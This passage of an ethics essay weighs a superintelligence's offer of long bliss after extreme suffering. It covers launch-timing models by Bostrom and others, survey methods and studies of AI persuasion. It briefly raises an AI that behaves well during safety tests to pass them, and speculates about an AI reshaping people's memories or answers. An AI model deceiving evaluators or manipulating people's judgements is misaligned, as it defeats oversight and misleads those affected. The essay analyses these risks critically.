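Waiting longest makes sense when research moves at a moderate pace, because very slow research gains little from the delay and very fast research is soon finished. Discounting future years favours a later launch, unless life afterwards would be so much better that impatient people want it sooner. The old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

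Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of all this exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point, then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He doesn't recommend a particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, work might move to less careful developers, or a temporary ban might become permanent.

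He also adds safety tests to the model. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk of catastrophe, and people initially consider risks of 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 percent equally likely, which averages to 50 percent. One pass would lower the average estimate to about 20 percent and a second to about 12 percent, even without any safety work in between. But this assumes that dangerous systems don't know how to pass. A system that recognised the test and behaved well until it was over would make people more confident for no good reason.

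Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, and mostly considers how good their lives feel rather than what they want. Someone who hopes humanity will flourish long after their own death may have a strong preference about the launch, but the model leaves that preference out. Bostrom himself says in a note to an online version of the paper that an overall verdict would have to consider other important factors.

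*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) supports far more caution. It models a planner who chooses on behalf of humanity whether to build an AI that takes over the economy. Consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year without the AI. If the planner builds it, consumption might grow by 30 percent a year, or everyone might die. The planner discounts the future at 3 percent a year.

If well-being rises by the same amount every time consumption doubles, the planner should accept a risk of immediate extinction of up to about 45 percent. If well-being has a ceiling, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic, the limit drops to about 1 in 100,000. With the ceiling they use, someone who consumes 1,000 times the bare minimum already has 99.9 percent of the greatest possible well-being, so unlimited wealth could add almost nothing. If the risk of extinction instead keeps growing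 as people get richer, the planner should never build the AI.

Even without a ceiling, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because 30 percent growth would make up the loss in about seven years.

Bostrom's limit of 97 percent is so much higher than Growiec and Prettner's 1 in 100,000 largely because his AI gives each person about 1,360 extra years of life, while theirs only makes people richer. They acknowledge that lower death rates would make the gamble more attractive. They also count the well-being of later generations as a loss if humanity goes extinct, which Bostrom leaves out.

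Yudkowsky and Soares reject the choice in Bostrom's simplest model. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call "now or never" a false dichotomy, because people could take the time to build superintelligence properly. Delay would cost lives if superintelligence were going to save people, but they expect it to kill those same people. They would rather speed up ordinary medical research, with help from narrow AI, and preserve the brains of the dying until medicine can revive them.

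Some of this disagreement is about numbers. If the risk today were 99 percent, launching now would give people 14 years on average instead of 40, so waiting would also be better in Bostrom's model. If research then removed 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best wait would be about 16 years, and the risk at launch would still be about 19 percent. If brain preservation also saved half of those who died in the meantime, the best wait would be about 22 years, and the risk would still be about 10 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably find both risks far too high, and they have little reason to believe that the risk would fall so steadily.

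### When the worst outcome is not death

These models mostly weigh a risk of death against a better life, and leave out suffering. Bostrom gives every year of life a positive value, and Growiec and Prettner assume that well-being never falls below zero, the value they give to death, so neither model allows an outcome worse than dying.

Lasting torture can be added to Bostrom's simple formula. Suppose the launch has a small chance of leaving everyone in extreme suffering for 1,400 years, perhaps because rival AIs use people as hostages. If a year of this is as bad as 200 ordinary years are good, the highest acceptable risk of death falls quickly:

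| Chance of lasting torture | Highest acceptable risk of death |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 57% |
| 4 in 1,000 | 17% |
| 5 in 1,000 | The launch is never worth it |

In the last row, a 0.5 percent chance of torture and a 99.5 percent chance of an equally long good life amount to 199 good hours for each hour of torture. Someone who requires at least 200 should refuse even if there is no risk of death. For someone who requires 1,000, a chance of torture of about 1 in 1,000 is enough to rule out the launch. People who think no happiness can outweigh torture have to decide what to do about far smaller chances. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the actual chance. It should also be compared with the chance of similar suffering without superintelligence, which isn't zero either.

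The possibility of torture also gives people a stronger reason to wait. Suppose the launch carries a 0.5 percent risk of death and no other danger, and five years of research would halve that risk. Waiting lowers people's average remaining life from 1,393 years to about 1,237, because about 12 percent of them die in the meantime. If the 0.5 percent is a risk of torture instead, and a year of torture again cancels 200 good ones, launching now is slightly worse than killing everyone painlessly. Launching after five years is worth about 619 good years per person, counting those who die before the launch.

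## Ways to find out what people would accept

Every exchange rate used so far, such as 200 good years for one year of torture, is an assumption. To find out what rates people would accept, we have to ask them. Health economists have asked similar questions for decades, because health services have to compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that relieve pain. We can adapt their methods to the superintelligence's offer, though the methods were designed for milder suffering and much shorter lives.

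### Trading years of life

In a time trade-off, people say how many years of life they would give up to avoid a health state. Suppose someone thinks ten years in a wheelchair followed by death would be as good as eight healthy years followed by death. The value of life in a wheelchair is then 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8, on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0.

This breaks down for a state worse than death, because people give up all ten healthy years and have nothing left to trade. Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, tested a solution on 121 people in Rotterdam. Anyone who traded away all ten years got a new choice:

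- Life A: *x* healthy years, then death.
- Life B: ten healthy years, then ten years in the bad state, then death.

If the state has value *v*, Life B is worth 10 + 10*v* and Life A is worth *x*. When the two lives seem equally good, *v* = (*x* − 10) ÷ 10. Someone who thinks four healthy years are as good as Life B therefore values the state at −0.6. The lowest possible answer, *x* = 0, means dying at once and gives a value of −1.

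A value of −1 means that a year in the state is as bad as a healthy year is good, which is an exchange rate of 1. Someone with a rate of 100, someone with a rate of 10,000 and someone who thinks no amount of happiness could be enough will all give this answer. Whether someone would accept the base case depends on whether their rate is above or below 1,000, so we can't use the standard version to find out who would accept it.

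The worst state in the Rotterdam study included extreme pain and extreme anxiety or depression. Its average value was only −0.1, but the answers clustered at 0 and −1, and some of the people who answered −1 might have given a much lower value if allowed.

If a question puts *L* healthy years before *d* years in the bad state, the lowest possible value is −*L* ÷ *d*. An earlier study used ten healthy years and five bad ones, so values could fall to −2, and 11 percent of respondents put the worst state below −1. To measure exchange rates up to 1,000, we could put 1,000 healthy years before one year of agony, or ten healthy years before about three and a half days of it. But people can't easily picture 1,000 years, and three and a half days of agony may be much less than a hundredth as bad as a year of it. Janssen and colleagues also report that people traded away more time when researchers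 gave them more to trade.

Older surveys used a question much closer to the offer. People chose between dying at once and living through some time in the bad state followed by healthy years. Someone who needed 9.75 healthy years to make up for three months in that state gave it a value of −39. Researchers considered such numbers too extreme and used arbitrary rules to rescale them so that none fell below −1. The original numbers would have been more useful for judging the offer.

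A version of this method for the superintelligence's offer would compare the offer with ordinary life instead of death. An interviewer could ask people whether they would accept one year of extreme suffering followed by *n* very happy years, after which their ordinary life would continue where it left off. The interviewer then raises or lowers *n* until the person can't decide whether to accept, and that *n* is the person's exchange rate between very happy years and years of extreme suffering.

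### Gambling on utopia

The standard gamble uses risk instead of time. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* explains the usual version, in which people choose between living in a health state for certain and taking a gamble that gives them full health with probability *p* and immediate death otherwise. The value of the health state is the *p* at which they have no preference between the two.

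For states worse than death, people choose between certain death and a gamble on either full health or the bad state. Death is valued at 0 and full health at 1. If someone is indifferent when the chance of full health is *p*, the value *v* of the bad state satisfies *p* + (1 − *p*)*v* = 0, so *v* = −*p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Someone who needs a 99.9 percent chance of full health therefore values the bad state at −999. The method sets no lower limit, but *Use of Bayesian methods to model the SF-6D* describes a survey in which researchers recorded the value as −*p*, which can't go below −1.

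We could ask how likely the utopia would have to be before someone accepted the offer. As before, an answer of 20 percent means an exchange rate of 200. If someone refuses even when the utopia is certain, we learn only that their rate is above 1,000. To measure higher rates, we can make the agony part of the gamble. People get 1,000 happy years with no suffering if they win, and a year of agony with no utopia if they lose.

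| Lowest chance of winning that a person would accept | Exchange rate |
|---|---|
| 17% | about 200 |
| 50% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 9,000 |
| 99% | 99,000 |
| 99.9% | 999,000 |

The difference between 99 and 99.9 percent feels small, but it changes the exchange rate tenfold. People who dislike gambling will also seem to have a higher rate than they do. And the method relies on continuity, so it can't give a rate for someone who holds the lexical threshold view.

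### Deciding for other people

In a person trade-off, people compare outcomes for different numbers of strangers. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* asked people to compare two health programmes and say how many patients the second would have to treat to be as good as the first. For the offer, we could ask how many strangers would have to get 1,000 happy years each to justify one other stranger's year of agony. An answer of 50 implies an exchange rate of 50,000 happy years for one year of agony.

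A total utilitarian with a rate of 200 should say that one person's 1,000 years would make up for five other people's agony. Most people would probably ask for far more when strangers suffer than when they themselves do, and the difference wouldn't make either answer a mistake. Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues asked 64 Americans to think aloud while answering both kinds of question (*Trading people versus trading time*, 2005). Among those who compared life-saving treatments, 68 percent mentioned principles such as equality or avoiding discrimination when they traded people, but only 5 percent did when they traded years.

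In one study's example, someone who thinks 50 years with paraplegia are as good as 40 healthy years should be indifferent between saving 125 people with paraplegia and saving 100 people without it. In earlier surveys, though, people valued the two groups' lives almost equally. Person trade-offs therefore measure people's views about fairness as well as how bad they think a condition is. After asking both questions, the study's interviewers showed people the number they had given in the person trade-off and the number implied by their first answer, and asked which fitted their views better. Surveys about the superintelligence's offer should do the same.

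### Comparing whole offers

In a choice experiment, people see two complete versions of an offer and pick one. They might choose between a month of agony for everyone followed by 500 happy years, and a year of agony for one person in a hundred followed by 5,000 happy years. After many such choices, a statistical model estimates how much each term matters. Participants don't have to state an exchange rate between suffering and happiness, which helps when the numbers are so unfamiliar.

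The model usually assumes that people weigh all the terms against each other. In *The use of composite time trade-off and discrete choice experiment methods*, 14 people thought aloud as they compared states of mental well-being, and six chose by considering only the features they cared about most. Someone who rejects every version of the offer that contains agony is also choosing this way. *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* warns that such people can give the average an infinite component, so analysts should count them separately.

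Choice experiments can also show whether people's answers change with the length of the suffering. In *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, almost half of the Australian adults interviewed would tolerate a very poor health state for a while, but after a certain point they preferred a shorter life in it to a longer one. That point ranged from three months to two years. The base case's one year falls inside that range, so we can't assume that a year of suffering is twelve times as bad as a month.

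A deliberative panel gives people more time to think. In Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, for example, 99 randomly chosen citizens discussed abortion over several weekends before voting on recommendations. A panel on the offer could hear from pain doctors, survivors of torture and philosophers who disagree. Its members would probably misunderstand the question less often, but they might follow whoever spoke most confidently. Organisers should therefore collect private answers before and after the discussion.

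### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. An AI following this proposal would judge the offer by predicting what people would say after they had understood agony and bliss, heard the arguments and noticed their own mistakes, rather than by counting votes.

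"Coherent" means that the AI should act where these predicted wishes agree. If 60 percent of people would accept the offer after this reflection and 40 percent would still refuse, the wishes don't agree. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require much stronger agreement to take a specific action than to refrain from one people would regret. Under that rule, lasting disagreement about the offer counts in favour of refusing it.

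It is unclear how the AI would give people the knowledge they lack. To know what a year of agony is like, they might have to go through one, if only in simulation. The order could also matter, since people may reach different conclusions depending on whether they learn about the agony or the bliss last. If the AI claimed that people would accept the trade if they understood it, nobody could easily check the claim.

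Current AI models are poor at a much easier version of this task. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) tested whether a one-hour interview by an AI helped a model predict a person's answers to moral dilemmas. With the interview, the model did no better than one that knew nothing about the person, or than guessing the majority's answer. A superintelligence could surely do better, but it would have to learn how people make decisions, which a description of their character may not reveal.

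### Why answers may be wrong

*People may ignore the numbers.* The earlier bird example comes from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), by Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues. They asked shoppers what they would pay to prevent the deaths of migratory birds. One group read that 2,000 birds were at risk, another 20,000 and another 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Exxon, which faced claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, paid for the research, though one of the researchers says the company did not influence it. Critics pointed out that the shoppers also read that even 200,000 was only about 2 percent of the birds, so those who thought in percentages had little reason to pay more.

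People might give the same answer whether they are offered 1,000 happy years or 100,000. They may have missed the difference, or they may believe that the value of happiness has an upper limit. Asking each person about both lengths would help to tell which, because someone who believes in a limit will give the same answer both times and can explain why.

*People may forget how long pain lasted.* In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 students hold one hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. The students also held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to a slightly less painful 15°C. When the students chose which trial to repeat, 69 percent picked the longer one, although it added 30 seconds of pain. They seem to have judged each trial mostly by its worst moment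 and its end.

*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) describes the same effect in a trial where doctors prolonged some patients' colonoscopies by leaving the instrument still for a short time at the end. Those patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant and were more likely to come back for another. An AI could similarly add an easier thirteenth month to the transition. Survivors might then remember the whole transition as less unpleasant, even though they had suffered for longer.

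This is mainly a problem with asking survivors. Read and Loewenstein (1999) found in *Enduring Pain for Money* that people do consider duration when they choose between future pains of a stated length, but their experiment also revealed a different problem.

*People may not know what they are agreeing to.* Read and Loewenstein made each of 82 people 15 offers of $1, $3 or $5 to keep a hand in ice water for one to nine minutes. One of each person's choices, picked at random, would later be carried out. Some people had already felt the water for 30 seconds, while others had only seen the bucket and heard the task described. Those who had felt the water accepted 4.2 offers on average, compared with 9.9 among those who had not.

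Yet the two groups gave almost identical ratings of how painful the water was or would be, so a survey that asked people only to rate the pain would have missed the difference. Memory can also fade. Among people whom the researchers distracted during the 30 seconds, those who chose immediately accepted 2.6 offers, while those who chose a week later accepted 5.6. If half a minute of cold water changes people's choices this much, a calm person's answer about a year of agony is probably too favourable to the offer, and nobody knows by how much.

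*People may answer differently when nothing is at stake.* The foreword to Desvousges and colleagues' study mentions three experiments with deer-hunting permits in Wisconsin, in which researchers compared what hunters said they would pay with real cash sales. The hypothetical answers were off by 25, 33 and 0 percent. Errors of that size would hardly matter for the offer, where people disagree by factors of a hundred. But hunters know what a permit is worth to them, and people have no such experience with buying a thousand happy years, so their answers about the offer could be less accurate.

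*People may refuse to trade at all, or trade everything.* In *What utility scores do mental health service users, healthcare professionals* and the public give to different conditions, 12 percent of the time trade-off answers gave up no years, while 26 percent gave up all ten. For psychosis, 49 percent of the participants gave up all ten. Averaging these answers treats the end of the scale as the person's real view.

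### When the answer is "no amount"

Someone who says that no amount of happiness would be enough may hold the lexical threshold view. But they may also mean that it would take more than they can imagine, that nobody should try to say how much happiness would make up for torture, or that they don't trust the AI. *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach* similarly notes that people who won't trade may sincerely prefer not to or may be protesting the exercise.

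Damschroder and colleagues excluded two people as protesters. One of them called the questions about trading people "disgusting" and compared them to choosing between one's own children. This is a moral opinion about the question, and we can learn little from it about how bad the person thinks paraplegia is. In the study of mental well-being, a woman who had been mentally ill said she would not live in the worst state however many good years came first. The researchers described her value for it as minus infinity. It would be a mistake to exclude her answer, because she understood the question, answered it and had experience of mental illness.

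Other studies suggest that many refusals are sincere. *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?* reports that five research groups all found that people who care more about prolonging life give up fewer years. People can also be horrified by a trade and still accept it. In *‘Like holding the axe on who should live or not’*, adults and adolescents found it grotesque to shorten an imaginary ten-year-old's life, but most still did it to spare the child the more severe conditions.

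A few more questions would help to separate the possible meanings:

- *Would you accept a year of mild toothache for 1,000 happy years?* Someone who objects to all such trades will say no, while someone who objects only to extreme suffering can say yes.
- *Would you accept a year of agony now to avoid ten years of it later?* The lexical view allows this trade because it reduces the total agony. Someone who thinks nobody should ever agree to agony will still refuse.
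- *Would you accept if you got the happy years first?* This removes the doubt about whether the AI will pay.
- *Is there some amount that would be enough, even if you can't say how much?* A yes means that the person has a very high exchange rate, or at least believes they have one.

How researchers treat people who say "no amount" can decide the result. Suppose 40 of 100 people accept the base case, 30 refuse it but would accept a longer utopia, and 30 say "no amount". If the researchers drop the last group as protesters, support rises from 40 to 57 percent (40 of 70).

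### When the AI asks the question

The superintelligence might ask people itself. It could talk to all 8 billion in their own languages, explain every detail and answer their questions, but it could also change their answers.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use in daily life. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Others had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion. Their views moved by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to change support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points.

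The hidden persuasion had little effect partly because the subject rarely came up, and 40 percent of those users never saw it mentioned. An AI that asks people about its offer has already raised the subject, so the single-conversation result is the better guide to its influence. A shift of 21 points among 8 billion people would change about 1.7 billion answers.

Human opponents would struggle to match a superintelligence at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders, including world-champion debaters, in written conversations about British policies. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. The AI's advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared when it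 had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. Limiting the length and speed of messages might therefore make today's models safer interviewers, but relying on this with a superintelligence would be rash.

An AI can also influence moral judgements directly. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot that followed either utilitarian principles or strict moral rules. The two groups began with similar views. Afterwards, the group with the utilitarian chatbot was about one standard deviation more utilitarian than the other, and two weeks later the difference was still about 0.7 standard deviations. If a utilitarian AI discusses the offer with everyone before they answer, their answers may partly reflect its moral theory.

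Even an AI that is trying to be neutral can ask leading questions. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) reports that AI phone interviews leave fewer questions unanswered than online forms but carry a higher risk of leading questions. Talking to an AI might also lead people to press "accept" without convincing them that the trade is good. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that the effects of AI conversations on attitudes did not predict their effects on behaviour, such as signing petitions.

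An AI would have less power to sway people's answers if it used printed questions instead of conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations with an AI were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same AI, and that more than a third of the conversations' effect remained a month later. It would be safer still if people wrote the questions and asked them before any AI had a stake in the answer.

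### A study of the offer

Researchers could carry out such a study now. They might recruit 2,400 adults and randomly assign them to twelve groups of 200, one for each combination of three versions of the scenario and four lengths of suffering. In every version, the suffering is extreme but leaves no lasting harm, the happy time is certain, and everyone's life then continues as before.

- *Own suffering:* you suffer, and you then get the happy time.
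- *Others' suffering:* one stranger suffers, and a different stranger gets the happy time.
- *Veil of ignorance:* one person suffers and another gets the happy time, and you have an equal chance of being either.

A total utilitarian should give the same exchange rate in all three versions. Someone who asks for 100 times as much in the second version as in the first is probably objecting to imposing the suffering, since the suffering is the same in both.

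The suffering would last a minute, a day, a month or a year. The interviewer would offer happy time in proportion to it:

| Length of suffering | Happy time at 1,000 to 1 | Happy time at 1 million to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| One day | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| One month | 83 years | 83,000 years |
| One year | 1,000 years | 1 million years |

If the exchange rate doesn't depend on how long the suffering lasts, all four groups should change their answer at about the same ratio. If longer suffering is disproportionately worse, the groups asked about a month or a year should demand a higher ratio.

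The interviewer would start at a randomly chosen rate of 10, 1,000 or 100,000 to 1, then move up or down by a factor of ten until the person's answer changed. If people who started at 100,000 ended up with much higher rates, the researchers would know that the first number had influenced them. Anyone who refused a million to one could choose "a larger amount", "no amount" or "I don't want to answer this kind of question". The interviewer would then ask them the follow-up questions about toothache, later agony and receiving the happy years first.

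About 400 participants, drawn equally from every group, would hold a hand in ice water for 30 seconds before answering. They would also choose whether to do it again for money, and one choice would be carried out. This pain is trivial compared with the transition, but if it changed their answers about agony, the answers of participants who skipped the ice water would be less trustworthy.

Another 300 participants would be people who have experienced extreme pain, such as cluster headache patients, people with severe burns and torture survivors. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tradeoffs between good and bad parts of lives* suggests asking torture victims whether any amount of good life would make them willing to relive it. The study would ask all 300 this question about their own worst experience. Researchers should recruit participants through doctors the participants already know, let them skip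 any part of the study and have a counsellor present. Even so, people still in the worst pain would be the least likely to take part, and the others might remember their pain as shorter than it was.

Everyone would answer again after two weeks, and half would spend a weekend in between on a deliberative panel. In the ice-water experiment, 51 percent of people made exactly the same number of trades a week later, and Read and Loewenstein suspected that they were partly repeating their earlier answers. The retest should therefore start from a different ratio. If the panel members' answers changed more than the others', the discussion probably caused the difference. If both groups' answers changed a lot in no particular direction, many people may not have a settled exchange rate.

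Human interviewers would read from a fixed script. To measure an AI's influence, the researchers could recruit 600 more people to discuss the offer with a chatbot, which would argue for it with 200 of them, argue against it with another 200 and stay neutral with the rest.

The researchers should publish the median exchange rate and the share of people who said "no amount", rather than rely on the average. If nine people have a rate of 100 and one has a rate of a million, the average is about 100,000, which describes none of them. With 200 people in each group, a difference of less than about 10 percentage points between two groups could easily be due to chance.

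## What people have said when asked

Nobody appears to have put the full offer to a representative sample in any country. Researchers, bloggers and pollsters have only asked about parts of it, such as how much happiness makes up for torture, or whether AI development should continue despite the danger. Answers about how much happiness makes up for suffering range from about three units for each unit of suffering to "no amount", and the wording of the question seems to explain much of that range.

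### Worlds of happy and tortured people

The most careful experiments are in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), in which Caviola, Althaus and colleagues asked Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people. Some are always extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, and the rest are always extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed than not. The average answer was about 76 percent, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one.

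Other participants in the same experiment imagined that everyone had both kinds of experience, and said on average that 75 percent of each life would have to be happy. So it made almost no difference whether the people who suffered were also the ones who were happy, although Rawls and Nozick thought this mattered enormously. But participants judged only whether such a world is better than nothing, not whether anyone may bring it about.

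The second experiment varied the intensity. Its 356 participants saw a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable, with very mild unhappiness at −1 and very mild happiness at +1. The last column shows how a total utilitarian who takes the scale literally would answer.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share who must be happy | Happy people per unhappy person | Total utilitarian's answer |
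|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 2.6 | just over 50% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 4.5 | just over 99% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1.6 | about 1% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 1.8 | just over 50% |

The averages change in the sensible direction, but by far too little. Taken at face value, the second row means five people who feel slightly better than neutral can make up for one person in the worst agony imaginable. The third row means a world where half the people are in perfect bliss and the other half are very slightly unhappy isn't worth having. Few people would stand by both claims if they saw them side by side. Participants may have started by assuming that a good world needs a clear majority of happy people, then adjusted a little for intensity.

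People might ask for extra happiness because they think suffering matters more, or because they imagine it as more intense. To separate these explanations, the third experiment told 278 participants that the happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense, and that people in this world would consider an hour of happiness plus an hour of suffering neutral overall. The average share of happiness participants asked for was still 62 percent across separate people and 60 percent within a life. However, the most common answer was 51 percent, and 37 percent of participants said 50 or 51, so a large minority apparently gave happiness and suffering equal weight.

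Very high exchange rates are also hard to see in percentages. The base case is 99.9 percent happy by time, so someone who would refuse it must answer between 99.9 and 100. Suppose nine people say 75 percent and one says 99.9. Their average is 77.5 percent, which corresponds to an exchange rate of about 3.4, even though one of the ten has a rate of 999. We therefore can't tell from the average in the first experiment how many participants would turn down the superintelligence.

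In an evaluation for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, Bruers argues that the experiments don't clearly show that people give suffering more weight, because the framing of the question may have biased the answers. Bruers suggests reversing the question to ask what percentage of people would have to be unhappy for the world to be worse than nothing. If the average answer were again about 75 percent, people would just be requiring a clear majority before judging the world good or bad.

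Contestabile (2022) thinks in *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* that the averages are more likely to be too low than too high. All the participants lived in the United States and were recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Contestabile points out that such people tend to be younger and better educated than average, and that people in comfortable circumstances may underestimate how bad suffering is for others. This is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it by repeating the experiments in poorer countries.

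### What happens when somebody has to press a button

People ask for far more happiness when the question makes them responsible for the suffering. Caviola and colleagues describe a small pilot study by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman in which 14 people imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. Everyone refused to press it. When asked how many minutes of pleasure would change their minds, nobody gave a number below 800. In a second version, the button gave ten people one minute of pleasure each, and all but one participant said that no number of people would be enough.

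The lowest answer was a rate of 800, which would just allow someone to accept the base case. Fourteen people are too few for a general conclusion, but larger pilots point the same way. Before their main experiments, Caviola's team asked 172 people about a button that would create a world with ten people who generally suffer and some number who are generally happy. The median answer was that the world would need 1,000 happy people, or 100 for each unhappy one. This rate is more than thirty times the one in the torture experiment, even though general suffering is surely milder than torture.

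The way a question is asked can change the answers even when the difference has nothing to do with responsibility. In another pilot, the researchers asked how many *times* more happy people than unhappy people a good world would need, instead of asking for percentages. The median rose from between 3 and 4 to 8.5. Replacing mild happiness and suffering with the most extreme kinds imaginable raised the ratio only from about 1.8 to 2.6.

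The same thing happened when the team asked about creating a single person. In one published experiment, 157 participants rated how much better or worse a world would be with one more person in it, on a scale where 4 means equally good. An extremely happy person got 5.1 and an extremely unhappy one got 3.1, about equally far from the midpoint. In a pilot, 101 people instead rated pushing a button on a magical machine that would create the person. Creating the happy person got 4.4, barely better than neutral, while creating the unhappy one got 1.4, close to the bottom of the scale.

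Taken alone, the second result suggests that most people share Tomasik's view that creating happy people isn't urgent, while the first suggests that they don't. The button questions are probably the better guide to the superintelligence's offer, because accepting it harms people. But the questions leave out the most unusual feature of the base case, which is that the person who accepts also suffers.

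### Burning, lava and damnation

In *A Small Mechanical Turk Survey on Ethics and Animal Welfare*, Tomasik (2015) asked about 100 people to imagine a genie offering them extra years of life if they first agreed to burn in petrol for one minute. The extra years would be happy, youthful and interesting, and would be added at the end of their normal life. Asked how many years they would need, almost half said they would not accept for any number, and most of the others wanted many years.

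The lowest answer on the list was "between 0 and 1 years". One happy year for one minute of burning is an exchange rate of about 526,000, so everybody who asked for more than a year has a rate far above the 1,000 of the base case. They should all refuse the superintelligence's offer, unless a year of such pain is less bad per minute than a single minute of it.

Tomasik lists several reasons to be careful with the survey results. He didn't say the genie was trustworthy, and some people may have thought their burns would never heal. The answer choices went up to a trillion trillion trillion years, which may have nudged people towards large numbers. Some people may not want to live much longer anyway. All of these would push answers upwards, so the share who truly think nothing could make up for a minute of burning is probably smaller than half. It would have to be far smaller for the survey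 to be consistent with the rate of 3 for the imaginary worlds.

A poll in a Facebook group for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, had a similar result. When asked how many days of extreme happiness would make up for one day of drowning in lava, more people chose "no amount" than any other answer. Some commenters would not accept even a one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) chance of a single minute in the lava. Another member of the community found these views very strange, because people constantly trade suffering for pleasure when they drink despite the hangover or stay up late to finish a series.

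Tobias Baumann, who chose "no amount", explained that the poll asked about his own preferences, and that the abstract prospect of bliss, however long, doesn't give him a strong desire for it. He said he would probably have answered differently about one minute of suffering. So his answer depends on how long the suffering lasts, as it does for the egoist who accepts a second of torture but refuses a year. It also shows that people can choose "no amount" because they have little desire for bliss, and not only because they think agony is infinitely bad.

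Other people who discuss ethics online give very different numbers. One forum writer would accept a second of extreme suffering for ten years of extreme bliss, a rate of about 300 million, but added that this figure changes greatly with the scenario. At that rate, the superintelligence would have to offer 300 million years instead of 1,000. Someone who replied would perhaps accept a gamble with a 10% chance of a strong dystopia and a 90% chance of a strong utopia, which implies a rate of about 9 if the two last equally long. Another forum user would, on most days, rather endure an hour of the worst pain they had ever felt than lose three hours of life. A fourth would live in a factory farm for 36.5 days to gain a year of human life.

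The largest survey of this kind is Alexander (2016), *Survey Results*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. In it, 1,090 of his social media followers answered questions about suffering and oblivion. They were told to choose whatever was best for themselves and ignore everybody else. One question was how certain they would have to be of going to Heaven before they preferred a world with both Heaven and Hell to one where death is simply the end. Of the respondents, 320 demanded certainty, 69 would accept certain damnation, and the rest gave answers everywhere in between.

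If Heaven and Hell last equally long, someone who needs a 90 percent chance of Heaven has an exchange rate of 9, and someone who needs 99.9 percent has a rate of 999. The 320 who wanted certainty, about 29 percent of the total, gave the answer the lexical threshold view implies, although some may have rounded up. The 69 are harder to understand. Either they think eternal torment is better than not existing, or they didn't picture torment. One blog reader commented that some versions of Hell sound fairly entertaining and would need only 60/40 odds, while the really bad ones would need close to 100 percent.

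Alexander also asked people to choose between dying painlessly at once and spending the rest of their lives working 16 hours a day as a McDonald's cashier. Another question offered ten more happy years or a long, mostly unhappy life that ended at 120. He expected people who preferred death on one question to prefer it on the others, but they were only slightly more likely to do so. Several readers complained that they couldn't tell how unhappy "unhappy" was, so vague wording may explain part of the weak relationship.

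### People who have been through it

Nearly everyone in these surveys was guessing what agony is like. People who have lived through torture or cluster headaches, which are attacks of extreme pain around one eye, can better judge whether happiness can make up for such pain. No sound study seems to have surveyed them. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggested asking them but did not collect answers.

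The closest survey is a pilot of 485 people. A group that works to prevent intense suffering ran it online between September 2024 and March 2025, asking how long people had suffered at different intensities over a year, and from what. The 45 people who gave usable answers about cluster headaches estimated an average of 112 days a year at 9 or 10 on a scale where 10 is literally unbearable. The organisers recruited partly through patient groups, so these were probably some of the worst cases. The organisers also think respondents overstated many of the durations.

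Some of the descriptions read like a refusal. One person with cluster headaches wrote that "you'd rather die than go through another attack". But this compares an attack with death. The survey recorded how much extreme suffering people reported, but included no question about what they would accept in return for it. This person was still alive when they responded, but that doesn't settle whether they would accept such a trade, because people may go on living for their families or out of fear of dying.

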